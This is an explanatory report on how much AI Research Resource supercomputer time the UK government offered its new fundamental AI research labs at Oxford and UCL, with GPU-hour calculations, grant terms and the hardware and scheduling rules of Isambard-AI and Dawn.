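# AI Research Resource compute for the UK's new government-funded AI research lab

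## What compute is and what the AI Research Resource provides

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's publicly funded set of supercomputers for artificial intelligence. Scientists, public bodies and smaller companies can use it free of charge once UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, has approved their project. In March 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) offered time on these machines, along with grant money, to a planned Fundamental AI Research Lab. By June the plan had grown to two labs, at University College London and the University of Oxford (Saran, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, 2026). The funding call offered 2 million GPU hours a year, but the amount of computation this provides depends on which chips are used. DSIT no longer exists, and whether the labs receive the computer time depends on several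 public bodies.

### Compute, GPUs and GPU hours

Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government's plan for public supercomputing, describes compute as one of the most critical inputs to advanced AI and forecasts that demand for it in frontier AI will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

The AI models now in general use are neural networks. A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with the user's input. A language model with a billion weights does roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each word-piece it reads or writes. Most of these calculations can be done at the same time, but an ordinary processor is slow at them because it works through varied instructions largely in sequence. AI research uses graphics processing units (GPUs),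 chips originally designed for video-game graphics, because they have thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel.

Training is the process that sets a model's weights, which start out random. Software feeds the model a batch of data, measures how wrong its predictions are, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A large run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and because the chips exchange results at every step, the connections between them matter nearly as much as the chips. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. One answer takes little computation, but the total grows with the number of users. In the roadmap, DSIT therefore planned purpose-built supercomputers for training, and cloud services mainly for inference and for work that splits easily into separate pieces.

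Much research consists of smaller experiments. Someone with an idea for a better training method might train twenty small models, half with the new method and half without, or alter or probe a model that somebody else trained. Each experiment uses little compute compared with a full training run, but researchers run many of them, and a good share fail. A lab that is short of compute can still do this work, but it tries fewer ideas in a year and uses smaller models.

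A GPU hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. A team uses 1,000 GPU hours if it reserves 100 GPUs for 10 hours or 10 GPUs for 100 hours. Reserved time counts even while a GPU is waiting for data.

The amount of work a chip does in that hour varies widely. The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, usually written FLOPS, though official documents sometimes drop the final S. DSIT put the AIRR's speed in 2025 at 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 21 quintillion operations a second. It calculated that a billion people with calculators, each doing one sum a second, would need about 665 years to match one second of the machines' work. The "AI" in the unit means that the arithmetic is done at reduced precision, which is precise enough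 for AI models and faster than the high-precision arithmetic used in, say, a climate simulation.

Suppose a chip has a rated speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second, which is close to that of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, in the number format most common in training. Real programs fall short of the rated speed because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other; 40% would be respectable. On that assumption 1,000 GPU hours give

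1,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The same 1,000 GPU hours give about 0.5 × 10²¹ FLOP on a chip with a third of the rated speed and the same efficiency. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for every word-piece in the training data. Training a small model with a billion weights on 20 billion word-pieces then takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 83 GPU hours on the faster chip and 250 on the slower one.

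To compare different machines, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. Three hundred of the slower chips in the example make 100 H100-equivalents. The consultancy Technopolis used the H100 as its unit when it estimated national demand for AI compute for the government, according to Salmon (2026), *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. The conversion is rough because it changes with the precision of the arithmetic and ignores memory. A chip with more memory can hold a model that doesn't fit on a nominally faster one. Software tuned for Nvidia's chips may also run badly on another maker's until somebody adapts it. These differences matter for the AIRR because the government's *AI Research Resource* page lists Nvidia, Intel and AMD among its hardware partners. Two million GPU hours is therefore an amount of access,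 and converting it into an amount of computation requires knowing which machine supplies it.

### Why the government set up the AIRR, and how it works

The AIRR dates from 2023. That November, Intel (2023) announced that Dawn, a new supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, "kickstarts" the recently launched programme. The pledge to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 came with the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025.

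The government's official reason for the programme is an "acute under-provision" of specialised public compute for AI users in research and development, as described in its guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. According to DSIT's roadmap, public systems were routinely oversubscribed, so researchers went elsewhere or scaled down their plans. Many machines served a single discipline and worked in isolation, and people from industry or interdisciplinary fields struggled to get access. As of July 2025, most of the existing systems were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

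This is a department's case for its own spending, and the first outside evaluation slightly complicates it. Salmon reported in November 2026 that London Economics, a consultancy, had found that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet its users' demand during the period it examined, though signs of strain were starting to appear as the government committed more of the computing time. This need not contradict the roadmap, because a new machine can have spare capacity in its first months while the wider system is short of compute. Technopolis estimated that national programmes meet only around 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. In its survey, national facilities accounted for just under a third of academics' usage, but the true share may be lower because Technopolis thought existing users of those facilities were over-represented among respondents. Even so, academics depend on public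 machines far more than industry does, which uses commercial cloud services heavily.

Taxpayers fund the AI Research Resource. Salmon puts the investment in the first stage at £250 million. According to government guidance, about £350 million is going into the original two machines by 2030, and the expansion has a separate budget of more than £1 billion. The original two are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge, although the government now lists Cambridge's newer Zenith in Dawn's place. The universities operate the machines. According to the University of Cambridge, DSIT and UKRI fund Zenith, and the university designed it, built it with AMD and Dell, and operates it.

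UKRI decides who gets in. It has offered several access routes, each with its own ceiling:

| Route | Who it is for | GPU hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing their code, from academia, industry or elsewhere | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed to applications in January 2026) | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |

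Every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. According to the trade site Startup Mag, Innovator applications go through a check on eligibility and remit, then a review by two experts in AI and supercomputing. UKRI expects Innovator applicants to have already used a Gateway award. If they haven't, it treats the first month as a trial and holds back the full award until the team has shown that its work runs properly and can scale up. Large supercomputers are hard to use efficiently, and a team uses up its hours even if its code leaves most of its chips idle.

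Under UKRI's terms, successful applicants to its ordinary compute competitions get machine time but no money. Funders call this in-kind support, meaning support given as a service. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan's written answer to a parliamentary question, describes the AIRR as free for scientists, public sector organisations, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. The offer to the labs was unusual because it combined a grant with compute. It was also unusually large, at two million GPU hours a year, more than thirteen times the largest Innovator award.

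### Which public bodies are responsible

Until July 2026, DSIT was the government department, under a cabinet minister, that set policy on AI and science. It secured the money and announced the lab. UKRI, which it sponsored, is the public body that distributes most of that money. UKRI accounted for roughly £10 billion, or 64%, of the £15.5 billion that DSIT spent in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the councils inside UKRI, pays the labs' grants. The labs get their GPU hours through UKRI's AIRR programme, which involves more of UKRI than EPSRC. The grants directory Granted AI lists EPSRC as one of eight UKRI councils and agencies behind the AIRR's open call of summer 2026. University staff in Bristol or Cambridge keep the machines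 running.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days, about a month after the two labs were announced. Science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which was renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Digital government went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to the National Audit Office, the government announced the change on 21 July. It published the details the next day in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

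That fact sheet does not mention the AIRR or the labs, but other documents all indicate that BIST is responsible for both parts of the offer, the grant and the GPU hours. BIST now sponsors UKRI, and it published the London Economics and Technopolis studies in November. The AI minister's official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists the "UK AI research resource" among his BIST duties. Narayan had answered Parliament's questions about the AIRR as a junior minister at DSIT before he became Minister of State for AI, jointly in BIST and the Cabinet Office, on 20 July.

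The joint post has drawn criticism. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Heloise Dunlop argued that the minister used to have a united department behind him and now has responsibilities split between two. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought AI policy was the most fragmented area, and quoted a consultant who expected to get no work done with officials before September or October. The National Audit Office gave a milder warning that BIST would have to keep delivery going while it merged staff and systems.

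For the labs, the split looks less damaging than for AI policy in general, because the research budget and the supercomputers moved to the same department. The weak point is how the supercomputers are shared. In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT guaranteed dedicated AIRR access to the AI Security Institute and to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. When DSIT ran everything, it could settle a clash between those guarantees and the labs' 2 million hours internally. Now a clash between the Institute and the labs would involve two departments, although Narayan is a minister in both. He oversees Sovereign AI at BIST and the Security Institute at the Cabinet Office.

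## What the lab was offered and what changed when it became two labs

The UK government announced the Fundamental AI Research Lab on 4 March 2026 in a press release, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. It offered up to £40 million over six years plus AIRR capacity "worth tens of millions of pounds", but did not specify the number of hours. UKRI's funding call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, offered a "guarantee" of 2 million GPU hours a year on top of the cash.

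UKRI planned to pick one winner quickly. Research organisations had until 16 March to declare an interest and until 31 March to apply. Interviews would follow in mid-April, and the grants would start on 1 May. Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of the government's AI ambassadors, was to chair the panel.

### How many hours UKRI promised

UKRI's wording on computer time varies within the call. In its outline of the whole award, UKRI guaranteed 2 million hours a year. It attached 3 million hours to the first research grant, which lasts 18 months, so the rate is the same. Under the funding details, however, it offered "the equivalent of up to 2 million GPU hours" a year, which is a maximum rather than a guaranteed minimum. A lab that got 1.5 million hours in some year would have grounds for complaint only under the guarantee.

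The "up to" sentence comes straight after one about a later five-year grant, so UKRI may have meant it only for those years. Or the phrase may be a funder's habit, since the call also uses it for every cash amount. UKRI told applicants that it would confirm extra grant conditions at the point of award, and those may clarify which it meant. The word "equivalent" is also imprecise, because UKRI named no machine or chip.

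At 2 million hours a year, a lab would receive 12 million hours over six years. Counting the grants separately would give 13 million, with 3 million from the first and 10 million from the second, because they overlap by six months. The first was to run from May 2026 to the end of October 2027, and the five-year grant was to start in May 2027. UKRI expressed its guarantee as an annual rate, so 12 million is the safer figure.

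A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual offer is equal to a fixed number of GPUs running day and night:

2,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 228 GPUs.

All supercomputers have some downtime. If the machine were available 90% of the time, supplying the same hours would take about 254 GPUs. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips that each include an H100 GPU, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. The offer to a single lab is therefore about 4% of that machine.

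A lab doesn't have to use a steady 228 GPUs all year. It could use 1,000 GPUs for twelve weeks and have nothing left for the rest of the year, or run small experiments most of the time and save hours for a few large runs. The call has no rule on carrying unused hours forward. That could matter in the first year, because a new lab uses little compute until it has hired people, and the first 3 million hours come with a grant that ends after 18 months.

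### Conditions on using the hours

The lab is guaranteed an amount of computer time, but the government keeps a say over when the lab gets it. Under the call, all use of the AIRR is subject to "scheduling prioritisation" in line with government objectives. UKRI gave a response to a national crisis and large-scale research for public benefit as examples of what might take priority. If that disrupts the lab's planned work, it is to get advance notice and help to reschedule promptly.

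National crises are rare, and few researchers would object to making way for one. The public-benefit example is much broader, because most big projects on a public supercomputer, including the lab's own, could claim to meet it. UKRI set no minimum notice period and no limit on how long it could displace the lab's work, and the only remedy it offered was rescheduling.

The interruption clause is a bigger risk for a lab that plans a few large training runs than for one that plans hundreds of small ones. Researchers usually save a copy of a half-trained model at intervals, so they can resume a stopped run with little lost computation, but they still lose the time. A run that needs several hundred GPUs at once also has to wait until that many are free, whereas small experiments can use whatever GPUs are available.

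Applicants also had to submit a plan for using the compute, as part of a document of at most four pages (plus a page for a diagram) that also covered their scientific vision, the lab's first six months and the risks. That seems like little detail for an award of this size. UKRI expects a trial run even for its much smaller Innovator awards, but it asked for none here. However, the document counted towards only one of the two main criteria. The other was the team's record, so the panel was choosing among experienced groups.

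The lab could not easily avoid these conditions by buying its own computers. UKRI barred it from spending the initial grant on any piece of equipment worth more than £25,000, and a server with eight recent Nvidia GPUs costs many times that.

### The cash and the stage gate

The call gives £40 million as both the total that EPSRC would pay over six years and the full economic cost of the five-year research grant. Full economic cost is what a project costs a university, including overheads such as buildings and administration as well as salaries and travel. EPSRC pays only 80% of that cost, and the university has to find the remaining 20%.

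| Grant | Planned period | Full economic cost | EPSRC pays | Computer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial research grant | 18 months from May 2026 | £7.5m | £6m | 3 million GPU hours |
| Training grant, for at least 10 doctoral students | 6 years | £1.9m | £1.9m | None specified |
| Second research grant, after the stage gate | 5 years from May 2027 | £40m | £32m | Up to 2 million GPU hours a year |

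All the cash figures are maximums. EPSRC's payments come to £39.9 million, which is the £40 million figure in the press release. The universities' share of the two research grants would be another £9.5 million.

About 80% of EPSRC's money is in the last row, and the lab had no right to it when it won the competition. It first has to pass a stage gate, a review that comes before the larger, five-year part of the funding. Around six months into the first grant, the lab submits a full proposal, and a panel of experts interviews the team. Until then the lab meets EPSRC and DSIT at least monthly. (BIST has presumably taken DSIT's place.)

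Probably 9 of the 12 million hours of compute depend on the same review. UKRI tied 3 million hours to the first grant, and a lab without a second grant would have few paid researchers left to use the rest. But UKRI did not say that the rest is conditional, and its guarantee of 2 million hours a year could cover all six years regardless of the review.

The doctoral students are more secure. Their grant lasts six years, and UKRI asked applicants to show that they could supervise the students whether or not the lab won the second grant. But UKRI specified no computer time for the training grant, so students in a lab that failed the review might have to apply for AIRR time through the ordinary routes halfway through their degrees.

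### Two labs instead of one

On 23 June, more than seven weeks after the planned start date, the government announced two winners. David Barber at University College London (UCL) leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. Jakob Foerster at Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial College London.

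In the UK government's press release *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, ministers presented the change as going "further than first planned", with two labs instead of one and up to £60 million instead of £40 million. The total rose by half while the number of labs doubled, so the maximum for each lab fell. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, puts BOLD's funding at £30 million. An equal split would give SOFAIR the same amount.

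The cut affects only the later years. UKRI said in its June statement that it would initially provide around £8 million to each lab. That matches the £6 million research grant and £1.9 million training grant in the call, so each lab began with what UKRI had planned for a single winner. About £22 million remains for BOLD after the stage gate, compared with the £32 million that a single lab could have won. UKRI attributed the expansion to the "significant opportunity" it had identified through the programme. This suggests that the panel saw two bids worth funding and that EPSRC found more money, but not enough to fund both in full.

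### Whether the compute doubled as well

Ministers announced more labs and more money but did not mention any change in compute. They repeated that the labs would have computing power "worth tens of millions of pounds", the phrase they had used for one lab in March. The phrase is too vague to show whether the compute increased. If 12 million GPU hours are worth £20 million, then 24 million are worth £40 million, and both are tens of millions. UKRI did not mention the AIRR offer in its June statement.

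If the labs share the original offer equally, each gets 1 million GPU-hours a year, the equivalent of 114 GPUs running continuously. If each gets the whole offer, they have 4 million GPU-hours a year between them, the equivalent of 457 GPUs, or a little over 8% of Isambard-AI. UKRI could also have chosen an amount in between, as it did with the cash.

BOLD seems to have the full first allotment of GPU hours to itself. The best evidence is *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), an advert for up to 12 research fellows on the website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. It lists "3M GPU hours on Isambard now" among the lab's attractions, which is exactly the amount UKRI attached to the first grant in March.

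The announcements from SOFAIR's partners give no such figure. Niven's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* both cover the award and the lab's aims without giving any hours. If BOLD has 3 million hours and the labs were sharing 3 million, SOFAIR would have none, which is hard to believe because it got the same initial cash and plans to train a large model of its own. Most likely, UKRI made the whole first-stage award twice, including the compute, for a total of 6 million hours over 18 months.

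This is an inference, and the advert is in some respects weak evidence for it. The advert was written to attract applicants, so it is likely to be upbeat, and it gives neither the period that the 3 million hours cover nor the programme that granted them. It also doesn't show what happens after the stage gate, when EPSRC's money per lab falls almost a third below the original plan and UKRI may decide to cut the hours in the same proportion. Doubling the hours for the full six years, to 24 million, would be a much bigger commitment than anything the government has announced.

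### BOLD's plans for more compute

In the same advert, BOLD describes its compute as "scaling toward 5,000 H100-equivalent". That many GPUs running all year would provide nearly 44 million GPU hours, about 22 times what UKRI offered one lab and almost as much as the whole of Isambard-AI. The AIRR grant cannot supply this under the terms of the call, so BOLD would need a far larger public allocation or substantial help from companies. The advert gives no date or supplier.

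The University of Oxford said in its announcement of the award, *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026), that BOLD wanted to "multiply" the government's investment through industry partnerships. According to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*, the chipmaker AMD has since signed a memorandum of understanding to provide compute worth up to £5 million during the lab's first 18 months. That is a lot compared with the £8 million of initial public cash, but it is tentative. AMD's spokesman said the company was "exploring" the arrangement and described what its aim "would be".

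Nvidia, AMD's main competitor, is also a collaborator. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* reports that an Nvidia executive said at BOLD's launch event the company had already given the teams behind the lab grants, compute and engineering support, and would continue to support them. He gave no figures for this support.

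UKRI said in the call that it expected significant contributions from partners, in cash or in kind, over the life of the lab. It did not allow applicants to include partners in the first application, but it expects them in the stage-gate proposal. A firm promise of compute from AMD or Nvidia would give BOLD more capacity and therefore improve its case for the remaining public money.

### Where the stage gate stands

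In its March call, UKRI aimed to confirm the outcome of the review by the start of February 2027, in time for the five-year grant to begin that May. In June it referred to an assessment in autumn 2026. The two dates are compatible if the labs submit their proposals in the autumn and the panel decides over the winter. The review should then be in progress in early December 2026, up to two months before the result.

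The proposal date may slip. UKRI had planned for a proposal about six months after the start of the grant, and the labs' funding became public only in late June. Six months from then is the end of December. A new lab would have very little to report in an autumn proposal. BOLD was still accepting applications for its first fellows until 15 September, so the panel will mostly be judging plans and partnerships.

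The fellowships last 12 months, and ELLIS lists possible extensions only as something the lab is exploring. BOLD does not give the stage gate as the reason, but a lab with firm research funding for only 18 months would find it hard to promise three-year jobs.

Kedar Pandya, EPSRC's executive director for strategy, called BOLD a "once-in-a-decade opportunity" at the launch, according to the University of Oxford. This public support makes an outright rejection look unlikely, although an outside panel will review the proposal and EPSRC could still award less than the maximum. UKRI has not said whether the two labs will compete for the remaining £44 million or so. It wrote the original rules for one lab, which would have had no rival at this stage.

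### Why "frontier lab" is a loose label

UKRI requires that the lab's work "not duplicate areas of emphasis in industrial frontier AI labs". In AI policy, a frontier AI lab usually means a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The call favours ideas that companies have passed over because they are too risky or too early-stage. One of its aims is to attract investment from frontier labs. Press coverage has sometimes described the new labs themselves as frontier AI labs, as in ITPro's headline about AMD.

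Two million GPU hours a year would be far too few to compete directly with those companies, but UKRI did not offer them for that purpose. Foerster said in June that the UK could not win by trying to outspend the largest technology companies on data and compute.

The line is not perfectly clear, because SOFAIR is developing an open-source model that the University of Oxford calls a "multimodal frontier foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, and a multimodal one handles images or sound as well as text. Companies put enormous effort into such models. SOFAIR intends to use its model in-house to test new designs, which fits the call well enough if the model stays small. A true frontier model would need far more compute than UKRI has offered.

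## Isambard-AI in Bristol

Isambard-AI holds most of the AIRR's capacity, and BOLD's advert for fellows lists "Isambard" as the source of the lab's 3 million GPU hours. The supercomputer sits in prefabricated units at a science park on the edge of Bristol. The university's Bristol Centre for Supercomputing runs it.

The local electricity supply determined its size. According to McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, the operators' technical paper, the university proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs in July 2023. DSIT then asked for the largest one that the site's 5 megawatts could power, and the manufacturers HPE and Nvidia managed to fit in 5,448. The operators expected the full system to be in service by the end of 2024, but it launched in July 2025. The government spent £225 million on it, according to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*

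### Chips and memory

Each of the 5,448 units is an Nvidia GH200 superchip, which combines an H100 GPU with a general-purpose processor called Grace. The processor prepares data and runs the parts of a program that don't suit a GPU. A direct link between the two carries about 900 gigabytes a second, much faster than the connection in many AI servers, where the processor is a separate component.

The GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory and the processor has another 120, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *System Specifications*. Because the link between them is fast, a program can keep data that doesn't fit in the GPU's memory in the processor's memory and fetch it when needed.

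Memory limits the size of model that a researcher can use. A weight usually takes two bytes, so a finished model with 48 billion weights would fill one GPU's 96 gigabytes. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores the corrections to each weight and a running record of earlier ones. One GPU can therefore train a model with up to about 6 billion weights, and in practice fewer, because the calculations also need working space. A node contains four superchips and could train a model about four times as large. Anything bigger has to be split across nodes.

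Isambard-AI's GPUs are H100s, so 2 million GPU hours there are roughly 2 million H100 hours. Under heavy load, they may run slightly slower than the H100s in a typical large server, which can each draw 700 watts, because the centre caps each superchip at 660 watts, shared between processor and GPU. But each has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the standard H100.

New users also have to rebuild some software, because Grace uses the Arm design and programs compiled for the Intel and AMD processors in most servers will not run on it. For a lab with experienced engineers, this should be a one-off nuisance.

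### Power, cooling and storage

At 660 watts each, the superchips can draw about 3.6 megawatts together. A mixture of water and coolant flows through small pipes in the hardware and carries the heat outside. Cooling adds about 6% to the computer's electricity use, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, and all the power comes from renewable sources in the UK.

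The operators built Isambard-AI in two phases, the first with 168 superchips and the second with 5,280. Phase 1 ranked fourth for energy efficiency in June 2026 on the supercomputer list that TOP500 (2026) publishes twice a year. The university also advertises the machine as the fourth greenest in the world, but that ranking covers only phase 1. The list has no power figure for phase 2, though its efficiency is probably similar because both phases use the same chips.

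The machine has nearly 25 petabytes of storage, all flash memory. The largest system should write up to 1,980 gigabytes a second, according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues. Write speed matters when a long training run saves its progress. For a model with 70 billion weights, the saved copy is about a terabyte, which would take half a second to write at the full rate and longer in practice. Each project can store up to 200 tebibytes (about 220 terabytes) of shared data, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *How Isambard works*. The centre backs up none of it, so the labs will need storage of their own.

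### Why the network matters

Each superchip has its own card for HPE's Slingshot network, which connects the nodes. The card carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second, a small fraction of what the links inside a node can carry.

When many GPUs train one model, each usually works on a different part of the data. After every step, they have to combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next. For a model with 8 billion weights, the corrections come to 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a single network card would need 0.64 seconds to send them once. Software hides part of the delay by sending the corrections for one part of the model while the GPU is still calculating those for another. If the network can't keep up, the lab uses up GPU hours while its GPUs sit idle.

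*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes training a language model on a cluster of 504 GPUs, reports that one slow node is enough to stall the entire job. The team kept 3 of the cluster's 63 nodes as spares. The problem grows with the number of nodes, so the network largely determines whether thousands of GPUs can work on one model or only on separate experiments. A lab whose experiments each fit in a single node hardly needs the Slingshot network.

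How fast a network has to be depends on the model. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) used recordings of AI programs at scales of up to 4,096 GPUs to calculate how running time would change with a faster or slower network. For Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, running time depended mostly on how much data the network could carry per second. For some other programs, including one that runs the much smaller Llama 8B, running time was nearly the same across a wide range of networks. These are estimates from a mathematical model, although the team checked its method against real hardware.

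According to Bonato and colleagues, links between nodes usually run at 25 to 200 gigabytes a second, and Isambard-AI is at the bottom of that range. The 504-GPU cluster has newer, faster chips and twice as much network capacity per GPU. Isambard-AI's network is therefore most likely to limit the largest training runs.

The Swiss supercomputer Alps is closely comparable to Isambard-AI, because its nodes also have four GH200 superchips and four Slingshot cards. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the speed of language model training on Alps varied significantly from run to run, even when the whole system was reserved. It lists network congestion and file system problems as suspected causes. A lab planning a big run in Bristol should probably allow some spare hours.

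### Two measures of speed

Isambard-AI is rated at 21 exaFLOPS for AI, about 97 times the 0.2165 exaFLOPS it scored on Linpack, the standard supercomputer test.

Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a very large set of linear equations. TOP500 lists Isambard-AI's problem as having 10.4 million unknowns. *Isambard AI*, Lockwood's technical notes on the machine, reports that the run took 58 minutes on 1,260 of the 1,362 nodes.

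Most of the gap comes from precision. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, while the AI figure is for 8-bit numbers, which hold one or two. An 8-bit number takes an eighth of the memory, and the circuits that multiply 8-bit numbers are much smaller, so Nvidia can fit far more of those circuits on a chip. An H100 can do about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but its 64-bit limit in the Linpack entry works out at about 55 trillion.

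The AI figure is also a theoretical maximum, whereas the Linpack score was measured, at 78% of the machine's theoretical 64-bit maximum. The AI figure relies on sparsity, which doubles the rated speed by skipping half the weights in a fixed pattern, and ordinary training doesn't use it.

The advertised 21 exaFLOPS is much too optimistic for planning a training run. Training usually uses 16-bit numbers, and at that precision an H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second, which gives the whole machine about 5.4 exaFLOPS. At 40% efficiency it delivers a little over 2 exaFLOPS, about a tenth of the advertised figure. Some developers now train partly in 8-bit, which recovers some of the difference.

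### World rank

Isambard-AI entered the TOP500 list in 11th place in June 2025 and was still 11th that November. It fell to 13th in June 2026, according to TOP500, and to 15th in November 2026, as Salmon reported. Its score stayed the same through June 2026 while faster machines joined the list.

The rank is a poor guide to Isambard-AI's value for AI. It is based on 64-bit arithmetic, includes only machines whose owners choose to enter them, and depends on how well the test runs on each machine. In June 2026, Maximus-02, a commercial system in Buffalo, New York, had a higher 64-bit limit than Isambard-AI (343 petaFLOPS against 279), but it reached only 156 in the test and came 18th.

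### The labs' share of the machine

If every GPU ran all year without a break, Isambard-AI would supply

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours.

The 2 million GPU hours that UKRI offered a single lab are 4.2% of the machine's annual total, equal to running the whole machine for 367 hours, or about 15 days. If SOFAIR and BOLD each have 2 million GPU hours a year, together they have 8.4%, or about 31 days.

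If downtime leaves 90% of those hours usable, one lab's share rises to 4.7% and two labs' share to 9.3%. *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025) put the University of Bristol's own allocation at 5%. That would be up to 2.4 million GPU hours a year, slightly more than UKRI offered one lab.

### How researchers use their hours

UKRI awards a project GPU hours, which appear in the project's online account as node hours. One node hour is four GPU hours, so a lab with 2 million GPU hours would see 500,000. Any member of the project can use them. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Accounting* guide explains that the charge depends on whichever resource a job uses most. A job that occupies two of a node's GPUs but all its processor cores is charged for four GPUs.

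Researchers can't simply start a program. They submit a job, which is a request for a certain number of GPUs for a certain time, and scheduling software called Slurm holds it in a queue until enough GPUs are free. The project must have enough hours left to cover the full time requested, even if the program is likely to finish early. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Job scheduling* page sets these limits:

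| | Main queue (phase 2) | Interactive pool (phase 2) | Phase 1 queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | General AI work | Debugging and short experiments | General AI work |
| Size limit | No stated limit below the queue's 5,280 GPUs | 16 GPUs per job | 32 GPUs per project at any time |
| Longest job | 24 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Running jobs per user | 256 | 1 | None stated |
| Charge | Standard | 50% extra | Standard |

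The 24-hour limit gives other users a turn and lets staff install security updates without killing long jobs. A week-long training run has to save its progress and continue as a chain of at least seven jobs, each of which may have to wait in the queue.

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing also expects projects to spread their hours evenly. Its *Resource Management Model* says that using a year's allocation in a single month "would not be fair to other users". Unused hours carry over from month to month but expire when the project ends, and some awards set a monthly or quarterly minimum. UKRI already applies usage quotas to projects in its *AI open access call* of summer 2026. Unless the labs have negotiated different terms, they can't save most of their hours for one large run at the end of the year, and BOLD has reason to start using its first 3 million hours before it has finished hiring.

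### One job across much of the machine

The Linpack run shows that a single job can use more than 90% of Isambard-AI, at least for an hour. The centre's rules allow any technically sound request within a project's allocation and the queue limits. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wanted the service to suit both users who need thousands of GPUs for months and those who need one GPU for an hour.

A lab with 2 million GPU hours a year could use all 5,280 GPUs in the main queue for a short time. Running them for 24 hours would take 126,720 GPU hours, about 6% of that allocation. But the machine already runs at more than 90% of capacity, according to Olson, and its operators want money for a larger successor. To make room for such a job, Slurm would have to keep GPUs idle as other jobs finished, which could take nearly a day. If those jobs finished at an even pace, each GPU would be idle for 12 hours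 on average, wasting about 63,000 GPU hours unless short jobs filled the gaps.

The centre prioritises quick access to small amounts of compute over keeping every GPU busy, so a request of this size would probably need a reservation, with a start and end time agreed in advance. The operators planned for reservations from the beginning. A day on most of the machine therefore looks possible by agreement, but several weeks does not, because the lab would run out of hours after 16 days. A more realistic large run is 1,000 GPUs for a week, which would use 168,000 GPU hours, almost exactly one month's share of 2 million.

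## Dawn in Cambridge and the capacity still to be added

Dawn, the AIRR's other original machine, has Intel GPUs, and less than a fifth as many as Isambard-AI. Zenith, a newer Cambridge system, now runs beside it with AMD chips. A lab with 2 million GPU hours a year would take up a large part of either machine, so any big increase in the labs' compute depends on machines the government has promised but not yet built.

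### Dawn's Intel chips

Dawn has 1,024 Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 chips, four in each of its 256 Dell servers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* user guide. Each GPU has 128 gigabytes of memory, a third more than each GPU in Isambard-AI. Dawn entered early service in January 2024.

Dawn has fallen quickly down the TOP500 list of the world's supercomputers. It ranked 40th when it launched in November 2023, according to Calleja (2025), who directs Cambridge's research computing service. It was 92nd two years later and 117th in November 2026, as Salmon reported. Its score of 19.46 petaFLOPS, listed in TOP500's *Dawn* entry, is only 36% of its theoretical maximum, while Isambard-AI reached 78% of its own. The TOP500 test is weak evidence about AI training, but it suggests that Dawn's Intel chips are harder to use at full capacity than Isambard-AI's chips.

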